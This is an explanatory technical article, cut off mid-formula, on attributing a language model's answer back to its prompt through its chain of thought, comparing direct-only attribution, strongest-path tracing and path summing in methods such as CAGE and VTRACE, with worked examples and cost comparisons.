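# Attributing a model's answer through its chain of thought: summing all paths or tracing the strongest one

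## How a prompt influences an answer through generated reasoning

Attribution means finding which parts of a language model's input led to a given part of its output. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, so the answer depends on that reasoning as well as on the prompt. An attribution method for such a model has to follow influence from the prompt into the reasoning, and from the reasoning into the answer. Researchers disagree about whether to add up the influence along every chain of intermediate words, score the single strongest chain, or follow only a few steps.

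### Tokens, traces and internal states

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals or punctuation marks. In models that accept pictures, small patches of the image serve as tokens too. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one to come next, appends it to the sequence and repeats. If the prompt has $P$ tokens, each later token $x_t$ comes from the distribution

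$$p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}), \qquad t > P,$$

so it can depend on the whole prompt and on everything the model has generated so far.

In chain of thought, a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. These steps can run to hundreds or thousands of tokens (*Hold Onto That Thought*, 2025). The reasoning trace is everything the model generates, up to and including the final answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the reasoning tokens, the symbols the model computes with, from the reasoning text, what a person gets by reading those symbols as English. Attribution concerns the tokens. A sentence that reads like the decisive step may have had little effect on the answer.

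The model passes more than tokens from one position to the next. At each position, it computes a series of internal states, one per layer. These are lists of numbers that start out representing the token at that position and then take in information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. From these states the model computes vectors called keys and values, and it stores them in the KV cache for every later position to use. So when the model draws on a word in its reasoning to produce an answer, it uses the keys and values it computed at that word's position, which can carry information from the prompt as well as the word itself.

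### What an attribution score measures

An attribution score is a number that estimates how much a source influenced a target. The source may be a token, a sentence or a whole document, and the target is the generated token or span that someone wants explained. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a set of tokens as influential if removing them would substantially affect what the model generates. Scores can be tested against this definition, since removing a high-scoring source should lower the probability of the target more than removing a low-scoring one.

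Context attribution traces a model's statement to sources in its prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for documents supplied along with a question, and distinguishes sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. Suppose a model misreads a sentence in a news article and generates a false statement. Nothing in the article supports the statement, but the misread sentence caused it, so context attribution in this sense should identify that sentence. If the statement came from the model's training instead, the article should get no credit.

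Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry proposed thought attribution in 2025 to identify which parts of a model's reasoning led to its final response. This is useful because a response often heavily condenses the reasoning before it. But thought attribution does not trace that reasoning back to the prompt, so someone who wants to know which line of a contract or which part of a photograph mattered must also find out where the thoughts came from. Tracing an answer through the reasoning to the prompt combines these two steps.

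### How a prompt word loses its credit

A model is asked how many bottles a café keeps if it buys 7 crates of 12 bottles each and returns 9 bottles. The model writes that 7 × 12 = 84, then that 84 − 9 = 75, and then gives the answer, 75. It can copy the final "75" from a few tokens back without returning to the "12" in the prompt, even though a different number there would have changed the answer.

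Direct attribution measures how much an earlier token influences a later one, without crediting any token in between. Direct-only attribution computes these scores for the target, keeps those of the prompt tokens and discards the rest. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) calls this procedure row attribution and describes it as standard practice among attribution methods for generated text. In the café example, it discards the large score on the written "75" and reports only the direct scores of "7", "12" and "9". If the model answers immediately in a single token, this loses no indirect influence, because no generated tokens come between the prompt and the answer.

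Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, compared Qwen3-8B answering directly and reasoning first on a retrieval task in which the model must find several key items scattered through a long text. The model answered correctly in both settings. They then attributed the final answer with AttnLRP, which passes relevance scores backwards through the network. As the reasoning grew longer, the share of the total score that fell on reasoning tokens rose from about 80% to over 90%. The fraction of known key input tokens that appeared in the top 10% of the ranking fell from 26% to below 10%.

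The second result is more worrying. The answer did depend on the reasoning tokens, so their large share of the attribution is not an error in itself. But the second measurement ranked only prompt tokens, so the reasoning tokens could not have pushed the evidence down the list. The order among the prompt tokens themselves had got worse. These results cover one model, one kind of task and one attribution method, and the size of the drop may well differ elsewhere.

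Separate evidence suggests that reasoning tokens function like the written "75". *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026), a paper on how single token choices affect a model's final result, cites causal evidence from Zhu and colleagues (2025) that some chain-of-thought tokens store intermediate results and pass them on.

### The token graph

To recover the lost credit, a method also needs the direct attributions between generated tokens, which the token graph includes. Each token is a node, and each direct attribution is a weighted edge from an earlier token to a later one, so the graph has no loops. A path is a chain of edges from a source to the target, and its score is the product of its edge weights.

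Here are invented weights for the café problem. Say the final "75" takes 0.90 of its direct influence from the "75" in the subtraction, 0.05 from "84" and 0.02 from the "12" in the prompt. The "75" in the subtraction takes 0.50 from "84", and "84" takes 0.45 from "12". Ignoring small remainders, three paths lead from "12" to the answer:

| Path from "12" to the final "75" | Score |
|---|---|
| straight to the answer | 0.02 |
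| through "84" | 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225 |
| through "84" and the "75" in the subtraction | 0.45 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.2025 |

Direct-only attribution gives "12" a score of 0.02. Tracing the strongest path gives 0.2025, and summing all three paths gives 0.245. Both methods that follow the reasoning raise the score more than tenfold, and their results are close because one path accounts for most of the sum. The choice between them matters when many paths each contribute a small share.

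Nodes can be larger or smaller than single tokens. Walker and Ewetz give their definitions for tokens but work with sentences to save computation, and *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* relates larger units of a trace to the probability of generating later units. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, give every token a separate node at each layer, which matters when weighing their argument for a single path. The graph is a simplification at any of these scales. Walker and Ewetz present theirs as a structured abstraction, not a reading of the model's internal computation, and multiplying edge weights assumes that influence multiplies along a path.

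*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VTRACE, an attribution method for models that take images along with text, and gives an example in which the choice between summing all paths and following the strongest one matters a great deal. The model receives a picture of an officer as 176 image patches, and the officer's cap contributes to the target through words in the reasoning such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranks the cap 164th of the 176 patches, following the highest-attribution path ranks it 51st, and summing all paths ranks it 2nd. Someone who inspected the top fifth of the patches, about 35, would see the cap only if the ranking came from summing all paths.

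This one example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Yuan and colleagues chose it to motivate a method that adds up all paths, and another picture might have favoured the single path. The three ranks also don't establish that the model relied on the cap. Testing that requires changing the input and observing what happens to the output.

### Two routes for indirect influence

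Indirect influence passes through at least one intermediate token, and it can do so in two ways. In the text route, the prompt changes which words the model writes, and those words shape the answer. If the café's crates had held 10 bottles each, the model would have written "70" instead of "84", and the answer would have been 61. In the state route, the text stays the same, but the model's internal state at an intermediate token carries information from the prompt, which the model uses when it answers. For example, the state at "84" might encode that the number counts bottles, although the token itself is only a number.

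Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, offer evidence for the text route. They added hints to multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. Write $x$ for the original prompt and $x_h$ for the prompt with the hint, $c$ for the reasoning the model wrote without the hint and $c_h$ for the reasoning it wrote with it, and $p$ for the probability of the hinted answer. They then computed two averages over questions:

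$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\,]$$

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\,]$$

The indirect effect is measured by giving the model a prompt without the hint but with reasoning generated when the hint was present, so any change in the answer must come through the reasoning text. With the professor hint, this effect was distinguishable from zero for all three smaller models on every dataset, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was in metadata that gave the answer away, while the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was a pattern of black squares marking the correct options in worked examples.

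Zaman and Srivastava used another language model to select reasoning that never mentions the hint. That model had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so some of the selected reasoning probably did mention it. These errors weaken the claim that the hint's influence was unspoken, but not the claim that the reasoning text carried it.

Their "direct effect" includes more than direct influence as defined here. With the hint added to the prompt and the old reasoning $c$ left in place, the model recomputes its internal states at every position of $c$, and the hint alters those states. The hint can then affect the answer directly from the prompt or through the altered states, and the measurement combines both effects. Isolating the effect through the states requires holding the text fixed and intervening on the states.

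An experiment in *MEMENTO* (2026) comes close. The method has a model condense blocks of its reasoning into short summaries, called mementos, and then work from the summaries with the blocks hidden. Normally, the model computes each memento's keys and values while it can still attend to the block being summarised. For comparison, the researchers discarded these and recomputed them from the prompt and the mementos alone. The memento text was identical in both conditions, but accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, so the original keys and values evidently held information that the words did not. That information came from the hidden reasoning and not from the prompt, which stayed visible throughout. The experiment therefore shows that stored states can carry information missing from the text, but not how much of a prompt's influence is carried this way in an ordinary trace.

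Later sections depend on this distinction because the usual test of attribution scores treats the two routes differently. The test alters the prompt, keeps the text of the trace fixed (a frozen trace) and measures how much less probable that text becomes. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *DeltaTrace* that, in their version of this set-up, the response tokens stay fixed but their hidden representations can change with the prompt. The altered prompt can therefore still affect the answer through the state route, but not through the text route. If the café prompt has "10" instead of "12" but the trace keeps "84", the model still has "84" to subtract from when it reaches the answer.

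Much also depends on which tokens the test scores. If it scores only the final "75", the frozen "84" may shield that token almost completely. If it scores the whole trace, it will detect that the "12" in the written "7 × 12" has become unlikely, but not that writing "10" there would have led to a different answer. An edge in the token graph can represent either route, depending on what its weight measures, so a path score may include influence through the text that a test with a frozen trace cannot confirm.

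## Measuring direct influence between every pair of tokens

The café example used invented edge weights. A real method has to compute a weight for every pair of tokens it connects, usually by borrowing an attribution method that explains one prediction at a time. The model makes one prediction per generated token, so applying the attribution method to every prediction produces a table with one row for each receiving token and one column for each earlier token. Walker and Ewetz designed their path-summing method, CAGE, to accept any such attribution method and tried it with five. Below, $s_{ij}$ is the score of source token $i$ for receiving token $j$.

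### Changing the text and measuring again

Sentence removal is the simplest of the five. It replaces one sentence with end-of-sequence tokens, the markers that normally close a text, and measures how far the log-probability of a later token falls:

$$s_{ij} = \log p(x_j \mid \text{original text}) - \log p(x_j \mid \text{text with } i \text{ replaced}).$$

If the final "75" has probability 0.9 with the full text and 0.3 without the sentence, the score is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. A negative score means the sentence made "75" less likely.

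Context length probing, as Walker and Ewetz implement it, replaces sentences in the same way but compares the model's whole distribution over possible next tokens before and after. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It can detect that a sentence shifted probability from the token "76" to the token "84", even if the probability of "75" didn't change. However, the score is never negative, so it can't distinguish a sentence that supports the target from one that opposes it.

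A run of end-of-sequence tokens in the middle of a prompt is unusual input, and some of the drop may come from that rather than from the missing words. ReAGent addresses this by replacing words with plausible alternatives generated by a second, smaller language model. But a word's score then depends on its replacement. For example, "12" would get a very different score if it were replaced with "10", which changes the problem, than if it were replaced with "twelve", which means the same thing.

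All three measures can understate the influence of repeated tokens, which are common in reasoning. The café trace contains "12" twice, once in the prompt and once in the written "7 × 12". Replacing either one leaves the other available, so both may score low even though the model needed at least one of them.

### Gradients and attention

Integrated gradients replaces the input gradually. A token enters the network as a list of numbers called an embedding. Walker and Ewetz move from the embedding of the end-of-sequence token to the real embedding in 20 steps, and at each step they compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's score for the target changes as the input changes. In its standard form, the measure is

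$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\left\langle e_i - e_{\text{end}},\; \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial e_i}\Big|_{\text{step } k}\right\rangle,$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of the source, $e_{\text{end}}$ that of the end-of-sequence token and $f_j$ the model's score for the target. The intermediate steps matter because the gradient at the real input can be close to zero when the model is already almost certain of its answer.

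Attention times gradients multiplies these scores by attention weights, which give the proportions in which a position draws on earlier ones. Walker and Ewetz sum the attention weights across all layers and attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that compute these weights. Attention alone would give a high score to a token that the model attended to but did not use. Multiplying by integrated gradients lowers that token's score. It also gives the scores a sign, which attention weights can't provide because they are never negative.

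### VTRACE's measure

Yuan and colleagues compute VTRACE's edge weights from one ordinary run of the model over the finished trace, without changing any input. In each layer, attention adds an update to the internal state at every position. The update is a weighted sum of vectors, one from each earlier position and head, so it is possible to calculate how much each source contributed. Within one layer, the contribution of source $i$ to a later receiver $j$ is

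$$c_{ij} = \frac{1}{\lVert \Delta_j\rVert_2}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha_{ji}^{h}\,\langle \tilde f_i^{h},\, \Delta_j\rangle.$$

VTRACE sets negative contributions to zero and averages over the layers. With $c_{ij}^{(\ell)}$ for the contribution in layer $\ell$, the weight of the edge is

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\max\left(0,\, c_{ij}^{(\ell)}\right).$$

- $L$ is the number of layers and $H$ the number of heads in each.
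- $\alpha_{ji}^{h}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives to source $i$ when it updates position $j$.
- $\Delta_j$ is the layer's whole attention update at position $j$, and $\lVert \Delta_j\rVert_2$ is its length.
- $\tilde f_i^{h}$ is the vector that the head takes from source $i$, minus the average of such vectors over all input tokens of the same modality. For an image patch the average covers all image patches, and for a prompt word it covers the prompt text.
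- $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the inner product, which is large and positive when two vectors point the same way.

Each layer's term is the length of the source's contribution along the direction of the update. In a made-up case with one layer, one head and vectors of two numbers, the update is (4, 3), which has length 5. It comes from one generated word and the image's only two patches.

| Source | Attention weight | Vector | Score without subtracting the mean | Score with it |
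|---|---|---|---|---|
| cap patch | 0.50 | (4, 2) | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| sky patch | 0.25 | (4, −2) | 0.5 | 0 (clipped from −0.3) |
| generated word | 0.25 | (4, 10) | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The scores in the fourth column add up to 5, the length of the update. Subtracting the patches' mean of (4, 0) removes what they have in common, which might be little more than a signal that this part of the input is a picture. The cap keeps what distinguishes it from the sky, and the sky loses its score.

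VTRACE subtracts means only from image and prompt tokens, so the generated word keeps its whole score. In this example, the subtraction moves credit from the input towards the reasoning. It would do the opposite if the shared part pointed against the update. Subtracting the mean helped a little when Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE with and without it. They used deletion RISE, which removes the highest-ranked tokens first and gives a lower score the sooner the response becomes improbable. Without the subtraction, the score rose from 0.327 to 0.340 when they ranked image patches alone, and from 0.187 to 0.200 when they ranked patches and words together.

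FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues introduce, also works from internal vectors. If $z$ is one source's contribution to a resulting vector $y$, its score is

$$\max\left(0,\; \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z\rVert_1\right),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The score is the amount by which $y$ would shrink if the contribution disappeared. Pan and colleagues point out that this measures how much of a source's representation carries over into the target and not a direct causal effect, which they check separately by changing the input. The same caution applies to VTRACE. A source can account for most of an update that later layers then ignore, and VTRACE's formula covers only attention, leaving out the feed-forward parts of each layer that process the state further.

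### What each measure counts as direct

CAGE treats each score from the borrowed method as the direct effect of one token on another. This is only roughly true for the measures that change the input. If someone replaces the "12" in the café prompt and keeps the rest of the text, the score from "12" to the final "75" also includes influence by the state route, through the state at "84". Gradients also include this influence because they pass through the states at intermediate positions.

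This means that a method that adds the direct path from "12" to "75" to the path through "84" can count the same influence twice. Information that travels from "12" through the state at "84" is included in the edge from "12" to "75", because replacing "12" changes that state. It is also included in the edge from "84" to "75", because replacing "84" removes the state. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, and it would depend on how much of the influence travels through that state.

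VTRACE's weights are closer to the definition of direct influence because each measures only what attention transfers from one position to another within a layer. Information that reached "84" from "12" counts as coming from "84", and tracing paths can then pass that credit back to "12".

But VTRACE's edges leave out an earlier token's effect on which later token the model writes, which CAGE's edges include. In CAGE, the edge from "12" to "84" measures how much "12" raised the probability that the model would write "84". In VTRACE, it measures how much "12" contributed to the state at "84" once "84" was already there. A CAGE edge can therefore represent the text route, while a VTRACE edge follows the state route, so summing all paths measures different things in the two methods.

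### How much the choice of measure matters

Walker and Ewetz ran all five measures with and without path summing, so their results show how much the choice of measure matters. The table gives results for Qwen 3 8B on two of their tests. The first is deletion RISE on MorehopQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The second is coverage on arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant sentences. Coverage is the fraction of relevant sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit, so higher is better.

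| Measure | RISE, direct-only | RISE, all paths | Coverage, direct-only | Coverage, all paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence removal | 0.305 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.425 |
| Context length probing | 0.249 | 0.236 | 0.423 | 0.446 |
| ReAGent | 0.307 | 0.233 | 0.250 | 0.436 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.582 | 0.580 |
| Attention × gradients | 0.383 | 0.369 | 0.406 | 0.399 |

When no paths are traced, replacing integrated gradients with context length probing lowers RISE by 0.146. Summing paths improves RISE by at most 0.075, about half as much, and does so with sentence removal. On this test, the choice of measure therefore matters more than whether the attribution accounts for the reasoning.

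The test favors sentence removal, though. It replaces sentences with end-of-sequence tokens and records the change in the probability of the response, which is almost exactly how sentence removal computes its scores. Coverage doesn't give sentence removal this advantage, and integrated gradients scores highest on it by a wide margin. Integrated gradients also leads the direct-only results on two of the other three models, but on Llama 3 8B it scores 0.160 against 0.441 for context length probing, so none of the five measures is a safe default.

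### Tokens or sentences

To get the sentence-level scores for their experiments, Walker and Ewetz split the text at line breaks and then with a standard sentence splitter. For measures that score tokens, they average over every pair of tokens in the two sentences:

$$\bar s_{IJ} = \frac{1}{|I|\,|J|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{j \in J} s_{ij},$$

where $|I|$ and $|J|$ are the numbers of tokens in the source sentence and the receiving sentence. With sentence removal they skip the averaging, since removing a sentence already gives a single score for it.

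Averaging can hide the influence of a single important word. Suppose the "12" in a 10-token prompt sentence influences the "84" in an 8-token sentence with a score of 4, and no other pair has any influence. The average over the 80 pairs is 0.05. If the prompt sentence had 20 tokens, the average would be 0.025, even though the model used "12" in the same way. CAGE later divides each receiving sentence's weights by their total, which cancels the effect of the receiving sentence's length but not that of the source's. A long source sentence with one vital number therefore gets less weight than a short one whose number has the same influence.

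Treating each sentence as one node also hides the reasoning inside it. If the model wrote its whole café calculation as one sentence, the steps through "84" and the first "75" would fall within a single node, and no path could go through them. Walker and Ewetz note that CAGE gives the same result as direct-only attribution when the whole generation is one sentence.

Some methods use still larger units. In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues combine attention and gradients into scores, then pool those scores into a map of influence between reasoning steps. Such a map is easier to read and helps locate where a long trace stops drawing on its earlier steps. VTRACE keeps individual tokens and image patches, which is practical because its measure takes little compute. Keeping individual patches is probably necessary anyway, since an image has no sentences to group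 them into.

### Which tokens can receive influence

In CAGE, edges lead only into generated tokens, so every path starts at a prompt token and goes directly into the reasoning or the answer. This fits CAGE's measures, which explain the model's predictions, because the model did not write the prompt.

VTRACE allows an edge from any token to any later one, including from one prompt token to another. The argument for this is that the model's state at a prompt word takes in earlier parts of the prompt. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the image comes before the question, so the state at a word like "cap" in the question can absorb information from the matching image patches. When the reasoning draws on that word, it also draws indirectly on the image, but under CAGE's restriction the word would get all the credit.

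The drawback is that a prompt token's score then depends on how many other prompt tokens follow it. The influence of the first patch in an image can pass through every later patch and every word of the question, while the influence of the question's last word can pass only through the reasoning. The patch's extra credit may come partly from real use of the patch and partly from its position, and the table alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

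### Negative scores and scaling

Most of these measures can produce negative scores, which both CAGE and VTRACE set to zero. Walker and Ewetz explain that negative weights make path scores unstable. Each negative edge flips the sign of the product along a path, so the same source can appear to support the target along a path with two negative edges and oppose it along a path with three. Large positive and negative terms can also cancel, leaving an important sentence with no credit.

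Raw scores have another problem, even when they are all positive. Say one edge stands for a fall of 3 in log-probability and the next for a fall of 4. The path through both scores 12, which would outrank a direct edge of 5, though nothing in the model corresponds to a fall of 12. CAGE avoids this by dividing each positive score by the total for its receiver:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_{k<j}\max(s_{kj}, 0)}.$$

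The weights into each generated token now sum to 1, which makes the table row-stochastic. Each weight is a share of credit, and a product of shares cannot exceed 1. But shares don't measure how strongly the context determined a token. Two sources that lower a token's log-probability by 2.0 and 0.5 get shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and so do two sources that lower it by 0.02 and 0.005. As a result, a token that hardly depended on its sources passes on as much credit as one that depended on them heavily.

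VTRACE instead divides the whole table by its largest entry:

$$\widehat W_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij}}{\max_{k,l} W_{kl} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. No edge then exceeds 1, and the differences in strength between receivers survive. However, the weights arriving at one token can add up to much more than 1, and every edge now depends on a single entry somewhere in the table. If that entry were twice as large, a direct edge would keep half its score, but a path of three edges would keep only an eighth. One unusual pair of tokens can therefore change the balance between direct and indirect influence across the whole trace. Row-stochastic scaling does not have this weakness, since an unusual pair affects only the other edges into the same receiver.

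Walker and Ewetz tested their choices on 100 inputs from MorehopQA with Qwen 3 8B and 14B. They compared the row-stochastic table with the raw scores and with a table clipped at zero but not rescaled. The figures are deletion RISE scores, so lower is better. The direct-only column uses clipped scores.

| Model and measure | Direct-only | Row-stochastic | Clipped only | Raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
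| 8B, sentence removal | 0.241 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 |
| 8B, attention × gradients | 0.364 | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.354 |
| 14B, sentence removal | 0.179 | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.180 |

Walker and Ewetz's conclusion from the 8B results that relaxing either constraint "consistently degrades performance" holds for sentence removal but not for attention times gradients. With attention times gradients, the clipped table did slightly better than the row-stochastic one on the 8B model, and the two tied at 0.332 on the 14B model. Scores vary so much between inputs (a standard deviation of about 0.15) that a gap of 0.005 over 100 inputs means very little. Rescaling therefore made no detectable difference with this measure. With sentence removal it made a substantial difference, and on the 14B model it seems to account for the whole benefit of summing paths, because without it the path sum did no better than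 direct-only attribution.

The results also provide little evidence that clipping helps. The clipped and raw tables differ by at most 0.008, and the raw scores were slightly better on the 14B model. Walker and Ewetz did not test a table that keeps negative scores and rescales them, for example by dividing by the sum of their absolute values, so the experiment can't show whether clipping helps once the weights are rescaled. They do show examples in which unscaled negative values wiped out the credit of key sentences, but row scaling might have prevented some of that too.

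Clipping gives a source that counted against the answer the same score as one that played no part. Liang and colleagues give the example of a passage that names both William Shakespeare and William Walton, followed by a question about the author of the play. A person checking the answer might well want to know that one name counted for it and the other against it.

Liang and colleagues' method, DeltaTrace, keeps the signs. It runs the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the original prompt and once with the tokens under study replaced by end-of-sequence tokens, and records the difference in the response's log-probability. It then works backwards through the network and divides that difference among the prompt tokens. A gradient gives the slope of an operation at one point, but DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs. If an internal value changed from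 $a_0$ to $a_1$ and the operation's output from $h_0$ to $h_1$, the slope is

$$\frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}.$$

With these slopes, the positive and negative scores add up exactly to the measured difference. So negative scores cause instability when a method multiplies token-to-token scores that it measured separately, not simply because they are negative. DeltaTrace avoids this multiplication by dividing up one measured quantity. The tradeoff is that it scores only prompt tokens, not pairs of tokens, so it can't show which reasoning steps the influence passed through.

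### Computing cost

A forward pass runs the model over a text and gives the probability of every token in it. Removing sentences one at a time takes one pass for the original text and one for each removed sentence, because a single pass over the altered text rescores all the later tokens. A prompt and trace with 50 sentences would take about 50 passes, and removing single tokens from a 3,000-token text would take about 3,000.

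Gradient measures need backward passes, which compute how an output depends on the inputs. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) puts the arithmetic in a backward pass at about twice that of a forward pass. Roughly half of this normally goes on gradients for the model's weights, which attribution doesn't need, so the ratio for attribution may be closer to one. The number of passes is the bigger problem. With 20 steps per target, integrated gradients needs 12,000 backward passes for 600 generated tokens. Pan and colleagues say it can take more than 10 hours to explain a 5,000-token generation, or about 7 seconds per token. AttnLRP needs one backward pass per target token.

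VTRACE needs one forward pass to build its table and three more to balance the total credit of images against that of text. The table already contains every pair of tokens, so explaining more targets takes little extra time. Yuan and colleagues report 0.24 seconds for one target span and 0.26 seconds for all generated tokens. At about 3,000 tokens, on a 96 GB card, VTRACE used 31 GB of memory and AttnLRP used 87 GB.

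FlashTrace reduces the cost by never building the full table. The vector that a head takes from a source is the same for every receiver, and only the attention weight changes. For a target span $S$, the source's total contribution through one head is therefore

$$\sum_{i \in S}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j = v_j\sum_{i \in S}\alpha_{ij},$$

where, in this formula only, $j$ is the source and $i$ the receiver, and $v_j$ is the source's vector. The method adds up the attention weights first and handles each vector once, so the work grows with the length of the context and no longer with that length multiplied by the length of the target. Pan and colleagues put the cost of each step back through the reasoning at about one forward pass, and claim a speedup of more than 130 times over existing methods. The price is detail, since the result says how much a source contributed to the span as a whole and not to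 each token in it.

Published runtimes come from different models, machines and text lengths, so the table below gives orders of magnitude, not a ranking. Only the two middle rows come from the same comparison, in which Liang and colleagues timed DeltaTrace and FlashTrace on 16 examples with Qwen3-8B. The last row comes from *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces attribution across conversation turns and uses ContextCite as a baseline. ContextCite removes different parts of the context in each of 64 forward passes.

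| Method | What it explained | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | all generated tokens | 0.26 s | RTX PRO 6000 |
| DeltaTrace | whole response | 11.40 s for 16 examples, about 0.71 s each | MetaX C550 |
| FlashTrace, one step | whole response | 12.16 s for 16 examples, about 0.76 s each | MetaX C550 |
| ContextCite | one target | 9.5 s or 25.5 s, depending on the benchmark | A100 |

DeltaTrace also used a little less memory than FlashTrace, 18.76 GB against 21.49 GB. It handles attention in small blocks, so its extra memory grows in proportion to the length of the text. A full table of token pairs grows with the square of the length, but at 3,000 tokens it has only 9 million entries, or about 36 MB at four bytes each. The attention weights used to build the table take much more memory, since the model has a separate set for every head in every layer.

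Walker and Ewetz give no runtime or memory figures for CAGE. Pan and colleagues, who offer a competing method, say it needs a lot of computation. The ContextCite timings suggest roughly 0.15 to 0.4 seconds per forward pass. At that speed, removing each sentence from a 50-sentence text would take about 7 to 20 seconds, and removing each token from a 3,000-token text would take about 7 to 20 minutes. CAGE with sentence removal is therefore practical for checking individual answers, but building the same table token by token would be slow for more than a few traces.

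## Adding up every path with one matrix calculation

The café example had only three paths from "12" to the answer, so adding up their scores was easy. A real trace has far too many paths to list. If 600 generated tokens lie between a prompt token and the answer, and every token has an edge to every later one, a path can include or skip each of the 600, so there are $2^{600}$ paths, a number with 181 digits. CAGE and VTRACE both compute the exact sum of the path scores without listing any paths.

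### Five paths from each prompt token

This example uses an invented trace with two prompt tokens, $a$ and $b$, three reasoning tokens, $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$, and an answer, $y$. Each row of the table shows which tokens directly influence one generated token.

| Receiving token | from $a$ | from $b$ | from $g_1$ | from $g_2$ | from $g_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | 0.80 | 0.20 | – | – | – |
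| $g_2$ | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | – | – |
| $g_3$ | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | – |
| $y$ | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The rows sum to 1, as CAGE requires. The model relied mostly on $a$ while it reasoned, but it used $b$ much more than $a$ when it wrote the answer. Each prompt token has five paths to $y$:

| Path to $y$ | from $a$ | from $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| direct | 0.0400 | 0.3000 |
| through $g_1$ | 0.1760 | 0.0440 |
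| through $g_2$ | 0.1760 | 0.0440 |
| through $g_3$ | 0.1100 | 0.0220 |
| through $g_1$, then $g_3$ | 0.0704 | 0.0176 |
| **all five** | **0.5724** | **0.4276** |

Direct-only attribution ranks $b$ first, by 0.30 to 0.04, and so does comparing the strongest paths, by 0.30 to 0.176. Only the path sum ranks $a$ first, because $a$ has several moderately strong paths while $b$ has one strong path. The arithmetic can't show which ranking is right, since that depends on whether the model combines influence by summing over paths.

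### Why the sum has an exact formula

Let $A$ be the table written as a square matrix with a row and a column for every token, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge from token $j$ to token $i$. The rows for prompt tokens contain only zeros. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives

$$(A^2)_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik}A_{kj}.$$

Each term is the product of the weights on a two-edge path from $j$ through $k$ to $i$, and the sum covers every possible middle token. If either edge is missing, the term is zero. Multiplying by $A$ again adds one more edge to each path, so $A^n$ contains the total for all paths with exactly $n$ edges. For the answer in the example:

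| Number of edges | from $a$ | from $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0400 | 0.3000 |
| 2 | 0.4620 | 0.1100 |
| 3 | 0.0704 | 0.0176 |

In a graph with loops, the powers could continue forever. A token graph has none, so with $T$ tokens no path can have more than $T-1$ edges, and $A^T$ is all zeros. The whole path sum is

$$S = A + A^2 + \cdots + A^{T-1}.$$

Multiplying by $A$ raises each power by one:

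$$AS = A^2 + A^3 + \cdots + A^T = S - A,$$

since $A^T$ is zero. Rearranging gives $(I-A)S = A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Therefore

$$S = (I-A)^{-1}A.$$

The inverse always exists because $I-A$ is triangular with ones on its diagonal. The formula gives exactly the same total as adding up every path one by one, including the very long ones.

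### The formulas in CAGE and VTRACE

Walker and Ewetz write the result for CAGE as

$$Y = A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

This equals $S$, since the order of these two factors makes no difference. For VTRACE, Yuan and colleagues write

$$R = (I-\gamma\widehat W)^{-1} - I,$$

where $\widehat W$ is the table of direct scores divided by its largest entry and $\gamma$ is a number that controls how much longer paths count. Subtracting $I$ removes the path of no edges from each token to itself. With $\gamma = 1$ and the same edge weights, the two formulas produce the same scores, because

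$$(I-A)^{-1} - I = (I-A)^{-1}\bigl(I-(I-A)\bigr) = (I-A)^{-1}A.$$

But CAGE's tables have a row for each receiving token and a column for each source, while VTRACE's have the reverse. The scores that explain $y$ are therefore in row $y$ of CAGE's $Y$ and column $y$ of VTRACE's $R$. Reading row $y$ of $R$ by mistake gives the influence of $y$ on later tokens, which is zero everywhere if $y$ comes last.

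To explain several target tokens together, CAGE adds up their rows, giving each token equal weight. If the target is "75 bottles." and each token is a node, the full stop counts as much as the number, so someone who cares about the number should select it alone.

Walker and Ewetz also give a formula for a single target, their Equation 3, which doesn't match the matrix formula, their Equation 4. For a target at position $\tau$, Equation 3 is

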